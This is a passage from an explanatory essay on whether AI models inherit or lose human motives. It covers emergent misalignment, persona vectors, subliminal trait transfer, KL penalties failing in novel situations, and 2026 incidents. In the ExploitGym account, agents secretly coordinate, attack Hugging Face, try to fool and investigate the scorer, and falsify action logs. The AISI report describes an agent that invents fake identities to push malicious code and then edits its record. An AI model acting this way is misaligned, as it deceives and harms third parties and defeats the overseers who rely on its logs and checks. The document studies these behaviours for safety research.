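to one in favor of malice. If the user had asked for insecure code for a class, both programmers would have written it equally often, and the odds would have stayed at one to a million. Training doesn't literally do this calculation, but it may have a similar effect.

Researchers have looked inside models for such a character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that is strongest on quotes from morally questionable characters. Artificially activating this feature made a normal model more misaligned.

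Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of test on four open models. They trained each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions. The models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for models trained on good advice in the same fields. Amplifying a single feature in a model trained on good advice produced up to 62 percent misaligned answers, and weakening one in a model trained on harmful advice could lower the rate to about 1 percent. Amplifying randomly chosen features almost never had this effect, so the result doesn't come merely from disturbing the network.

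Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automatic way to find a pattern of this kind for any trait that someone can describe in words. Researchers have the model give answers that show the trait and answers that don't, record the network's internal activity each time, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activity while the model writes makes the trait stronger. With the vector for evil, the model starts talking about unethical acts, and with the sycophancy vector, it flatters the user. The team did this with two small open models. They also found that training on wrong answers to math problems made a model more evil and less accurate. They could partly predict such changes before training by checking how strongly the data activated each vector.

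Persona vectors are the best evidence so far that training on text can change something resembling a motive, since they affect the model's answers on many topics. But the researchers measured only what the models wrote, and a vector that makes a model talk like a villain may not make it pursue a villain's goals over a long series of actions.

### Other explanations for emergent misalignment

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow training wears away the model's earlier safety training. The bad character would then be what remains without that training, rather than a new one selected by the examples. The control with educational requests doesn't rule this out, because writing a deliberate bug for a teacher doesn't conflict with safety training and so might not wear it away.

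Vetter and colleagues found signs of both persona change and erosion. Bad training strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and playing uncensored characters, as the persona account predicts. It also weakened features for refusing requests and for being an assistant, as the erosion account predicts, and strengthening some of these weakened features reduced the misalignment. The two accounts may describe the same change, because a model that drifts away from one character has to write as another.

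Some explanations of emergent misalignment don't involve a persona. Vetter and colleagues cite one in which the effects of harmful training spread because its features lie close to toxic ones in the network's internal geometry. They also cite a study in which emergent misalignment followed training on purely aesthetic preferences. A persona account can explain that result only if certain tastes suggest a bad person, which is possible but much less obvious than that sabotaged code does.

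Whatever the explanation, emergent misalignment is evidence against the hope that the effects of good examples early in training will last. When Tice and colleagues trained their models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all of them became misaligned, including the one first trained on stories about good AIs. After the financial training, that model recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

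### Preferences hidden in numbers

All these experiments used text whose content was somehow related to the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can also pass between models through unrelated text. They gave a model a preference for a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, removed anything that referred to the animal, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model came to prefer the same animal. They named this effect subliminal learning.

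They explained it by the two models' shared starting point. A simplified version of the argument starts with parameters $\theta_0$. The first model, the teacher, has moved a small distance $\Delta$ from them, partly because of its new preference. For any input $x$, that move changes its output by about $J_x \Delta$, where $J_x$ describes how sensitive the output is to each parameter. The student also starts at $\theta_0$ and takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared error in copying the teacher's outputs. Up to a constant factor, the step is

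$$\eta \sum_x J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta$$

The dot product of the student's step with $\Delta$ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction. It equals $\eta \sum_x \lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2$, which can't be negative. So copying the teacher on numbers moves the student either partly toward the teacher or perpendicular to $\Delta$, even though the numbers have nothing to do with animals. The argument fails if the student starts from different parameters, because the same parameter may then have a completely different function in it.

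In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the shared start matters, using many versions of small models with known histories. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of the students favored the animal more than every control student did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models began with different parameters and read their training text in a different order, only 19 percent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The effect can therefore occur without a shared start, but it is then usually tiny.

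Studies of larger models agree that traits rarely transfer between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model's accuracy at counting letters rose to 59.8 percent in the best case after it was trained on unrelated answers from a version of itself that was good at the task. A model from another family did not improve after the same kind of training.

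A person and a network don't start from the same parameters, or even the same kind of parameters, so the doctor's kindness can't reach her copy through her appointment lists in the way a teacher model's preference for owls reaches its student through numbers. Her kindness would have to show in something she wrote or did, in a form that a very different learner could pick up. But ordinary prose may carry more than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through text that researchers had filtered to remove those preferences, so the doctor's notes might convey a little more about her than she stated.

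The risk is greater between AIs. Ten thousand copies of the doctor would start from the same parameters, so if engineers trained them on each other's notes, a bad trait in one could spread to the others through notes that looked harmless.

It's also unclear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that these studies use teachers that like the animal in question. A student that names the owl as its favorite may have come to like owls, or the concept of an owl may just have become more prominent in it. Researchers could find out by using a teacher that hates owls. If the student still named the owl as its favorite, it would have acquired the concept without the teacher's preference.

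### Human text as a bad example

If training text shapes a model's conduct, human text might be a poor choice. *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier* argues that natural selection favored people who looked after themselves and their relatives, so people cooperate when it benefits them. Employees, for example, act as if they care about the company until they resign. On this argument, a model that learns from such people learns to seek power, deceive, and pretend to be loyal. A superintelligent AI with these habits would have no reason to cooperate with humans, because they could offer it nothing it couldn't do better itself.

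The danger is real, but showing where a motive came from doesn't establish what it is. Concern for strangers may have evolved because it helped our ancestors' genes spread, but a doctor who sits up all night with a dying patient isn't secretly calculating her own advantage. Human text records that sort of devotion along with greed and deceit.

The essay's solution is to add perhaps a trillion tokens of synthetic text about AIs that want only what is good for people and nothing for themselves. The human text would stay, because a model trained only on text about saints wouldn't understand what real people need, and might reject them when it learned what they are like. The model would learn that there are two kinds of intelligent being, humans and AIs, and then that it is an AI.

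People have written many predictions that powerful AIs will have bad goals. In the essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alex Turner worried that a model that learns to predict such writing may develop bad goals itself. He called for experiments, and *Alignment Pretraining* was partly a response to his essay.

Its results support adding good examples more than removing bad ones. Removing text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices on the unmatched questions from 40 to 22 percent, while adding good examples lowered it to 6 percent. Many of the added documents described an AI that considered doing something bad and decided against it. A model that had never read about bad behavior could hardly learn to do this. In the version that added good examples at the end, about half a billion tokens were enough, far fewer than a trillion, though only for a small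 model on a narrow test.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. This may be because training a model to answer as a villain teaches it to behave like one, rather than just what villains are like. The difference could also come from some peculiarity of machine-written text.

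Other models wrote almost all the text that changed a model's conduct in these experiments, which limits what we can learn from the experiments about imitating people. The main exception is the removal of existing web text about AI, but the ordinary model's answers there were so close to chance that the improvement is hard to interpret.

### Would the kindness be real?

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that even a model trained only on kind words would merely be performing kindness. On their website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that, as far as they know, nobody had tried to build such a model as of late 2024. *Alignment Pretraining* is close enough to that experiment to compare, although its models were also trained on other web text.

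Emergent misalignment seems to be evidence against the view that a model's kindness is real. A model that had read millions of documents about good AIs recommended censorship after some training on reckless financial advice. People can also change for the worse, but bad financial advice doesn't usually make a kind person want to be a dictator, so it's easier to picture the model as an actress who was given a different script.

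Persona vectors are some evidence against the idea of memorized lines. If changing one internal pattern makes a model crueler about many unrelated subjects, the cruelty comes from something more general than memorized cruel sentences, and the same could be true of kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares, who compare the model to an actress, could accept this and say that the actress understands her characters very well. The experiments found patterns for both good and bad traits in the same networks, as one would expect if a network could play many parts.

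A character in the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* says that, for safety, it doesn't matter whether an actress is really drunk "as long as she stays in character". That makes the dispute easier to test, because researchers can check whether a model stays in character. Tice and colleagues found that models mostly kept their level of good behavior through another 728 million tokens of harmless training on quizzes and programming, but lost it when the new training was harmful. So the character is fairly stable in ordinary conditions, but harmful training is at least one way to change it.

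None of these tests could catch a model that was hiding its values until it had a reason to act on them, because the tests gave it no such reason. When a model picks the option in which an AI makes its successor loyal to itself, there is no successor, and the model gains nothing. Similarly, a doctor's right answers in an ethics exam don't show what she would do with ten thousand copies of herself. Tice and colleagues say that their questions measure tendencies, not what a model would carry out. They chose small models so that they could afford to train many versions, at roughly $35,000 each, but models of that size can't handle the long tasks in which an AI would have to act on its values.

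## What reward training and continued learning do to inherited motives

Engineers who want a model to carry out long tasks usually train it with rewards after it has learned to imitate people, and many want future models to keep learning while they work. Either kind of training could replace the motives a model picked up from people, even if imitation had passed them on perfectly. The doctor's copy might start out with her concern for patients and lose it over ten years of running clinics.

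Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, predicts something like this for any artificial superintelligence (ASI). He thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, and aren't ruthless by default because people aren't. But he sees only two workable ways for an AI to do impressive things. It can imitate people who do them, or it can aim for certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism. He doesn't think imitation can go far beyond what people already know.

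### What a frozen copy can't become

Byrnes spread the argument over two posts in 2026 and the discussions under them. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Training on a person's behavior captures what she knew and did when the records were made. Afterward, the imitator's parameters stay fixed.
2. If she spends months on an unfamiliar problem, her brain changes as she learns. The only practical way to find out what millions of such changes add up to is to make them.
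3. So a frozen imitator can't become what she would become by working on something new.
4. A system that invents whole new sciences must therefore keep changing its parameters.
5. Something has to decide which new ideas to keep, or errors will build up. That takes a standard of success.
6. As the changes accumulate, the system's behavior depends more on this standard and less on what it learned from people.
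7. It ends up pursuing the standard by whatever means work.

Suppose one network learns a game by trial and error, adjusting its parameters over millions of steps, and a second network learns to predict the first one's play at every stage, from clumsy to skilled. Engineers then freeze the second network. To keep improving as the first would, it has to reproduce the effect of millions of parameter changes without changing any of its own parameters. In one version, Byrnes imagines stopping the training of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, at a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. He is confident that an imitator trained on every stage up to that point couldn't reach 3500 on its own. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 2500 would score about 0.3 percent of the points against one rated 3500, so the imitator would have to discover a lot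 of chess that none of its examples contain.

For the second half, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. People invented new sciences after the Stone Age with no outside help, but he thinks today's models couldn't. If engineers changed them so that they could, the process that selected new ideas would have to depend on results, and after enough centuries almost nothing in the models would come from human text.

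Suppose the copies of the doctor were in that box, starting with her medical knowledge and her manners. If the box kept whatever ideas raised a survival figure, the medical knowledge of later generations, and perhaps their manners, would result from that selection.

Byrnes calls algorithms that search for the best way to reach an objective "ruthless-ifiers". In such a search, a goal of keeping people happy becomes maximizing the probability that they are happy, which could favor drugging them, and a rule against lying becomes a reason to avoid getting caught lying. Most people aren't ruthless, even though they also search for ways to reach their goals. He credits this to evolved social instincts, which nobody yet knows how to build into an AI.

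He expects superintelligence to come from a different, more brain-like kind of AI, not from modified language models. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that reinforcement learning alone determines the competent behavior of such a system. If he is right, it would inherit nothing by imitation. The argument about the box, however, applies to systems that begin as imitators.

### Notes instead of new parameters

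One reply is that a language model can learn without changing its parameters, by writing notes and reading them later. If the copy of the doctor finds that a treatment fails in a certain kind of patient, it can record this and look it up next time.

Byrnes doubts that notes are enough for a model to learn a new field. He imagines a model whose training text contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and which is then given a textbook on the subject and asked for new results. A textbook sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is. A person would study for weeks until the early chapters became second nature. But the model produces each token with one run through a fixed number of layers, and its parameters don't change between runs. However many notes it has added, he says, it has to make sense of all of them from scratch in each run.

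A commenter answered that the model can go beyond the textbook by writing many explanations suited to its own way of reading, and that reinforcement learning can teach it which ones help. The network also stores the results of processing earlier text, which can partly substitute for updated parameters. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but thought they might need much less of it than Byrnes supposes because they already know so much. Automating AI research, for instance, might not require a whole new field.

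Another commenter asked whether clever adults who forgot everything after an hour could still invent things by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes said no, because if each person had one hour and none had seen linear algebra, they would all run out of time before understanding the notes well enough to add anything.

Someone could run his version with the filtered training text as a real experiment, at least with a small model, but he says nobody has. Success at hard problems in existing fields wouldn't refute him, because his claim is about inventing and using concepts missing from the training text.

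Learning by notes would help preserve inherited values, though it wouldn't guarantee that they last. The doctor's concern for patients would stay in the parameters while the copy recorded new medicine in its notes, which engineers could read. But the notes could also change how the copy behaves. If reinforcement learning taught it to write useful notes, that training would still reward the copy by some standard of success.

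### Whether the standard of success has to win

Byrnes gives an example from Pac-Man in which an agent first learns from people who were always kind to the ghosts, then improves by reinforcement learning with the game's score as its reward. He expects the agent to quickly stop being kind to them.

This is surely right, because eating ghosts earns points. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of an action by $e^{0.01A}$, where $A$ is how many more points it earns than the alternative. The agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of sparing a ghost. If eating it earns one point more, a thousand rounds shift the odds by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, to about 222 to 1 in favor of eating it. If both actions earn the same, the odds stay at 99 to 1.

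So reward training is most likely to erode inherited kindness where being kind lowers the training score. Scoring the copy of the doctor on patients' recovery would push it to turn away patients who were unlikely to recover, but would not push it to be rude to patients.

Byrnes argues that training on results will usually favor a ruthless agent over an honest one, and at best will favor neither. A ruthless agent can notice when honesty earns a good score and act honestly too, but only the ruthless agent will take advantage when dishonesty earns a better one.

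A commenter objected that scheming has disadvantages. Someone who only pretended to care about his friends would have to keep track of both his real motives and the ones he claimed, and people are good at noticing pretense. Pretending might work less well than real concern if chances to cheat were rare and the penalty for getting caught were high. Engineers can also examine an AI's internals and rerun the same situation many times, which people can't do with their friends. The commenter thinks people evolved real concern for others under this kind of pressure to seem like good allies, so similar pressure might produce real concern in AI.

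Byrnes answers that evolution had no way to put a direct drive for many grandchildren into the brain, and that people don't plan well enough to pursue such a goal very effectively. Neither limit need apply to a superintelligence, so his argument is reasonable there. It is much weaker for a system of roughly human ability under close inspection, and he says it assumes nobody can read the AI's mind.

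Others expect the inherited values to help steer the later learning. People set goals that fit their values, get better at reaching them, and often notice when pursuing a goal starts to conflict with the value behind it. A doctor who tries to shorten waiting times may see that she is rushing her frail patients, and slow down. A model trained to imitate her could do the same if it started with a strong enough concern for patients. But the same parameters would store both that concern and the new skill, so the training that improved the skill could also weaken the concern that was supposed to guide its use.

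Engineers could also continue character training, which teaches a model to act as a particular sort of person, throughout the later learning. One commenter thought this had an over 50 percent chance of keeping AIs nice, but was less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes asked where the training data for the new learning would come from. He thinks people who work on language models often assume that somebody will solve continual learning and don't ask what it will reward.

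His question also matters for character training. Mixing the doctor's records into every round would protect her habits in the cases she recorded. But she would have no records of cases that arise only after centuries in the box, so the score would be the only guide there unless someone had an opinion about those cases.

The claim that imitation and the pursuit of outcomes are the only two options also looks too strong. As one commenter pointed out, people learn a great deal from observations that surprise them, which is neither of these. A system can check its predictions against what happens, with accuracy as the standard of success. Cohen and Hutter's reply to the argument about attention still gives a reason to doubt that a system scored immediately on each prediction would have a motive to change the world. But inventing a science also requires deciding which experiments to run over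 many years, and accuracy on the next observation is a poor guide to those decisions.

### Imitating a person who learns

In 2025, Cole Wyeth proposed a plan, developed with Abram Demski, that relies on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion that imitation is probably safe. It starts with a person who takes advice from an AI only slightly more intelligent than she is. Strict rules for their communication are meant to guarantee that she can expect to be no worse off, by her own values, for listening. Engineers record what she does with this help and train an imitator on the records. The imitator then takes her place with a slightly smarter adviser, and the process repeats.

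In the strictest version, she picks mathematical statements and the adviser tries to prove them. A program checks each proof, discards it, and shows her only whether it was valid. The adviser can choose only whether to supply a valid proof, so a hundred questions give it at most 100 bits with which to influence her. Wyeth hopes to extend the guarantees to looser kinds of advice, but most of the mathematics has yet to be done.

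Byrnes objected to the imitation step because he thinks a copy of a person could not spend months working something out, as the person can, so the first round would lose the ability the plan needs most. Engineers could add some other method of continual learning, but the result would no longer be a pure imitator, and Cohen and Hutter's argument would not cover it.

Wyeth replied that he wanted imitation throughout. People learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn the way people do. He expects this to require better algorithms, but he thinks it faces much the same obstacles as continual learning in general. He came to think that a future imitator could pass the chess test if it could also play about as many games as AlphaZero did. Byrnes thought this was no more plausible for chess than for science.

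Byrnes and Wyeth later partly agreed on a version in which engineers write down a family of learning methods that includes the one used by an adult named Joe, then use imitation only to identify his. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle. But he asked why anyone would then need advisers, since engineers could run a million copies of Joe at 100 times normal speed and set them to work on AI safety. At that speed, each copy would live through a thousand years in a decade. Wyeth answered that it might be hard to imitate someone faithfully for that long. No human has lived a thousand years, so it isn't clear what a faithful imitation would do.

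That answer applies to the doctor too. Suppose engineers found a learning method that reproduced how her views changed over ten years of practice. Other methods might fit the same ten years but lead to quite different views after a thousand. Imitating how she learns would be better than imitating what she knows, because her values would then help shape her later ones, but her records still wouldn't determine what her views would become.

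Wyeth now doubts his plan for a different reason. The plan requires an adviser only slightly smarter than the person, and a language model is hard to limit in this way because pretraining can use a huge amount of computation.

### The price of departing from the imitator

Companies already use a simpler safeguard when they train language models with rewards. They penalize the model for moving away from the imitator it started as. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If $\beta(a)$ is the probability that the imitator gives to action $a$ and $\pi(a)$ is the probability after reward training, then

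$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL, where $\lambda$ sets how strict the penalty is. For a single decision, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \propto \beta(a)\, e^{r(a)/\lambda}$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward.

Suppose the doctor's copy prescribes an antibiotic for a cold 10 percent of the time, and the reward for patient satisfaction is one point for prescribing and zero for declining. After training, the copy prescribes 15 percent of the time with $\lambda = 2$, 45 percent with $\lambda = 0.5$, and 94 percent with $\lambda = 0.2$. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens the penalty and preserves more of the doctor's restraint, but the engineers choose its value.

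The KL penalty becomes infinite if there is any chance of taking an action the imitator would never take, meaning one where $\beta(a)$ is zero. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that total variation distance, another common measure, is much worse in this respect. With that measure, only the actions that maximize reward become more likely, even if the imitator is perfect.

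But the penalty for a very unlikely action is small. If the imitator gives an action a 1 in 1,000 chance, taking it with certainty incurs a penalty of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. A chance of one in a million only doubles the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.2$, 6.9 nats take away about 1.4 points of reward. A trick that earned an extra point per patient, with no further penalty, would make up for that loss by the second patient.

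This would matter less if the imitator gave such chances only to things the doctor might do. Suppose she would never forge a satisfaction survey. Her records can't establish this with certainty, so the imitator gives forgery a probability of 1 in 1,000. That is still excellent imitation, because it adds only about 0.001 nats of loss. But an agent that forges surveys is then 6.9 nats from the imitator and infinitely far from the doctor. The agent can therefore be nothing like the doctor, even though training keeps the imitator close to the doctor and the penalty keeps the agent close to the imitator.

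### Why the penalty can fail in new situations

Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is worst when something happens for the first time. Their theorem is about an ideal imitator that, like the predictor in Christiano's argument, halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. For the doctor's copy, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Take any program that predicts the doctor well.
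2. Make a second program that predicts the same things until some event $E$ has happened, such as the copy gaining the power to replicate. After that, it predicts whatever actions would earn nearly the maximum reward.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first.
4. Until $E$ happens, the two make identical predictions, so no record of the doctor can lower the second program's weight relative to the first.
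5. When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore still gives the reward-seeking behavior a share of at least $2^{-\Delta}$.
6. An agent can switch to that behavior for a total penalty of roughly $\Delta$ bits, however long it carries on.

The extra length is

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something. $U$ is the reward to maximize, and it can be very short to describe if it just adds up a score. $K(E)$ is small if the event is simple. The third term is for a number that the search needs, namely the target reward $v$ times the probability $\xi$ that the imitator gave to everything so far. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search itself.

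If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, the whole switch would add up to about 69 nats. Spread over 10,000 decisions, that is 0.007 nats per decision, which would look like almost perfect imitation to anyone who checked only the average.

This is hard to reconcile with Cohen and Hutter's argument that a good learner would give little weight to a rule with an added exception, such as seizing the hospitals once the copy can replicate. For a pure imitator, a chance of $2^{-100}$ is effectively zero. But reward training favors whatever earns more reward, and the penalty for using the exception depends only on the exception's length.

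More records don't help much, because the difficulty of finding a simple event that hasn't happened yet grows with them more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest one from your second month of life. They also mention self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

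The theorem shows that a dangerous policy with only a small penalty exists, but not that training would find it. It also concerns an imitator that nobody can build. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is bad, which Cohen and colleagues think is likely for a capable agent that could seize control of its own reward.

### The teacher who stopped talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained an agent based on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the plain base model wrote the student's. Another program scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. They had trouble tuning the usual fixed penalty, so they instead gave the agent a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

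With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned 0.5 each. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. Most of the penalty came at the start, because once a conversation consists of blank lines, the base model predicts more of them. With 10 nats, the agent changed its behavior in the same direction, but the smaller budget kept it from going as far.

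GPT-3.5 compared the teachers' behavior and rated the base model's better than the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85 percent. Making the conversations longer on the same budget didn't weaken the effect. Empty replies became more common with 20 nats and stayed about as common with 10 nats.

Ten nats corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent was probably farther from real teachers than from the model of them. This is the same gap as in the forged surveys case, but in a real network.

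The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple pattern, and the agent exploited the base model's tendency to continue simple patterns. But under the theory, high-reward behavior is simple *because* it maximizes reward, and blank lines are simple for other reasons. The researchers did only seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little. Silence is also far less extreme than taking over a hospital. Still, the teacher got worse even though the reward seemed harmless and the budget was fairly tight.

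To fix this, they propose measuring the penalty relative to the cautious imitator that asks for help. As long as the true model of the doctor is among the imitator's serious candidates, the imitator's probability of forging a survey is never higher than hers. Any agent within 20 nats of the imitator is then within 20 nats of the doctor herself, and if she would never forge a survey, neither will the agent. Sometimes, though, no permitted action remains and the agent has to stop or ask her. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate one, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible.

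### How far reward training moves a model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) suggests that reward training disturbs a model less than supervised fine-tuning, which is further imitation of worked answers. Both methods taught new tasks about equally well, but reward training preserved more of the model's earlier knowledge and abilities and kept it closer to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence.

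Reward training can preserve more of what a model inherited than further imitation does, probably because reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts. Suppose a task has two equally good solutions, one that the model already produces 60 percent of the time and one that it produces 1 percent of the time. Rewards will mostly strengthen the common one, and a model that comes to use it every time has moved about 0.5 nats from the original, measured by KL divergence. If the model instead learns to copy worked answers that happen to use the rare solution, it moves about 4.6 nats.

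*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the model's distance from its starting point, measured on the new task, accounted for nearly all the variation in how much it forgot ($R^2$ = 0.96). *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning moved models less and harmed their other abilities less. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between distance and forgetting was only 0.52, an $R^2$ of about 0.27. It estimated each distance from 100 examples, and in some comparisons a model that had moved farther did not forget more. Distance is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting but can't fully explain it.

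These studies tested whether a model could still do its old tasks, not whether it kept its motives. A doctor can lose her concern for patients without forgetting any medicine. The studies also measured distance on ordinary examples. If an agent acted like the doctor's copy on every chart but differently once it could replicate, its distance on the charts would be zero. To learn anything about that case, engineers would have to compare the model before and after reward training in simulated situations where it could replicate, and add up the differences over a whole run.

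It is also hard to say how much of a finished model comes from rewards. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that he should be less sure that abilities come mostly from imitation, because reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. Byrnes replies elsewhere that reinforcement learning can use a large share of the computing power without having a large influence on the result. A model may write thousands of tokens on a task and receive a single pass-or-fail mark at the end. If it succeeds one time in ten, that mark carries about half a bit of information on average, whereas pretraining gives a correction for every token.

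He is right that computing power is a poor measure, but a little information can change a model's behavior a lot. The 20 nats that silenced the teacher are about 29 bits, which some 60 of those pass-or-fail marks could provide in principle. Real training would need far more marks. But the base model could already continue a page of blank lines, so the rewards only had to make it start one.

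## What agents have done in unfamiliar situations

In 2026, AI agents trained with both imitation and rewards broke into a company, tried to trick strangers and switched off safety alerts without being told to. Each incident has at least three possible explanations. Reward training may have taught the agents to get a high score by any means that worked. They may have picked up a human motive from the people they imitated, such as competitiveness or loyalty to a group. Or they may have been playing a character from stories, perhaps stories about AI.

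### A thousand agents and an impossible test

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared storage system. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

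ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken with the intended flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they thought the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had obtained the flag the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Instead they spent days trying to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find clues there. METR's investigators judged that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

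An AI system sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
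| Resetting the program they had to break | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. They did most of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

The agents' interest in the scorer is what one would expect if reward training had taught them to care about scores. At least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' records also wanted to tamper with the log of their actions, and about 7 percent managed to falsify parts of it in small tests. Yet they seemed unconcerned that the scorer might also read their written reasoning, which stated the plan openly. OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning, and the investigators suggest that the agents may have learned from reward training not to worry about it.

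The cooperation may also have come from training. OpenAI says its agents first communicated unexpectedly in May, and Wijk and colleagues note that this communication included unsanctioned message boards during training. If the boards helped agents score higher, training would have reinforced their use. A researcher also told the investigators that the agents had learned during training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

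Still, much of what the agents wrote to each other sounds like human loyalty. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others information. One promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds". The first wrote that its gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget (the amount of work it could still do), but that it should go ahead out of fairness. Another agent made an excuse people often make, admitting that the attack was outside its task but carrying on because "peers" were doing it.

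Many of the agents that volunteered for these sacrifices thought they had little left to lose, because they had already seen their flag and believed the scorer would fail them for it. One agent that still hoped to pass had invented a way to send the others information about the scorer after its own run ended, but it removed the device minutes before submitting because the risk to its task was too high. That fits a concern for scores better than loyalty. But an agent that cared *only* about its own score would have had no reason to help anyone once that score was lost, and the investigators didn't notice agents taking help while avoiding shared work.

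The third reading has some support in the agents' vocabulary, such as "collective", "swarm" and "permadeath". A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* points out parallels with "The Terrarium", a story on the same site in which agents also use emotional language to press others with little budget left to sacrifice themselves. The commenter added that the story is full of dread. One of the investigators replied that excitement seemed common in the reasoning they had read, though they hadn't studied emotional language systematically. Nobody has shown that the models learned from this story. The agents also differed from rogue AIs in fiction, which usually plot against people. They rarely thought about people, and almost all their efforts at concealment were aimed at automated checks.

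The readings can also be combined, since reward training could have supplied the aim while imitation supplied the ways of working together. The agents, most of them copies of a single model, assigned owners to tasks, gave each other vetoes and deadlines, and later signed messages to prevent impersonation. No person has worked with a thousand copies of himself, but the agents handled the situation much as a large office would. Ten thousand copies of the doctor might also organize themselves like good hospital staff and still work toward something she would reject.

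### Fake identities in a British test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident the same month, which it disclosed in August. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, giving them open internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code, and when challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

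AISI explains the behavior as an attempt to complete the task. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people or forbidden it to. The agent's persistence at its task fits well with reward training. Human swindlers practice this kind of deception and write about it, so the agent could have learned the method from people without learning a swindler's motives.

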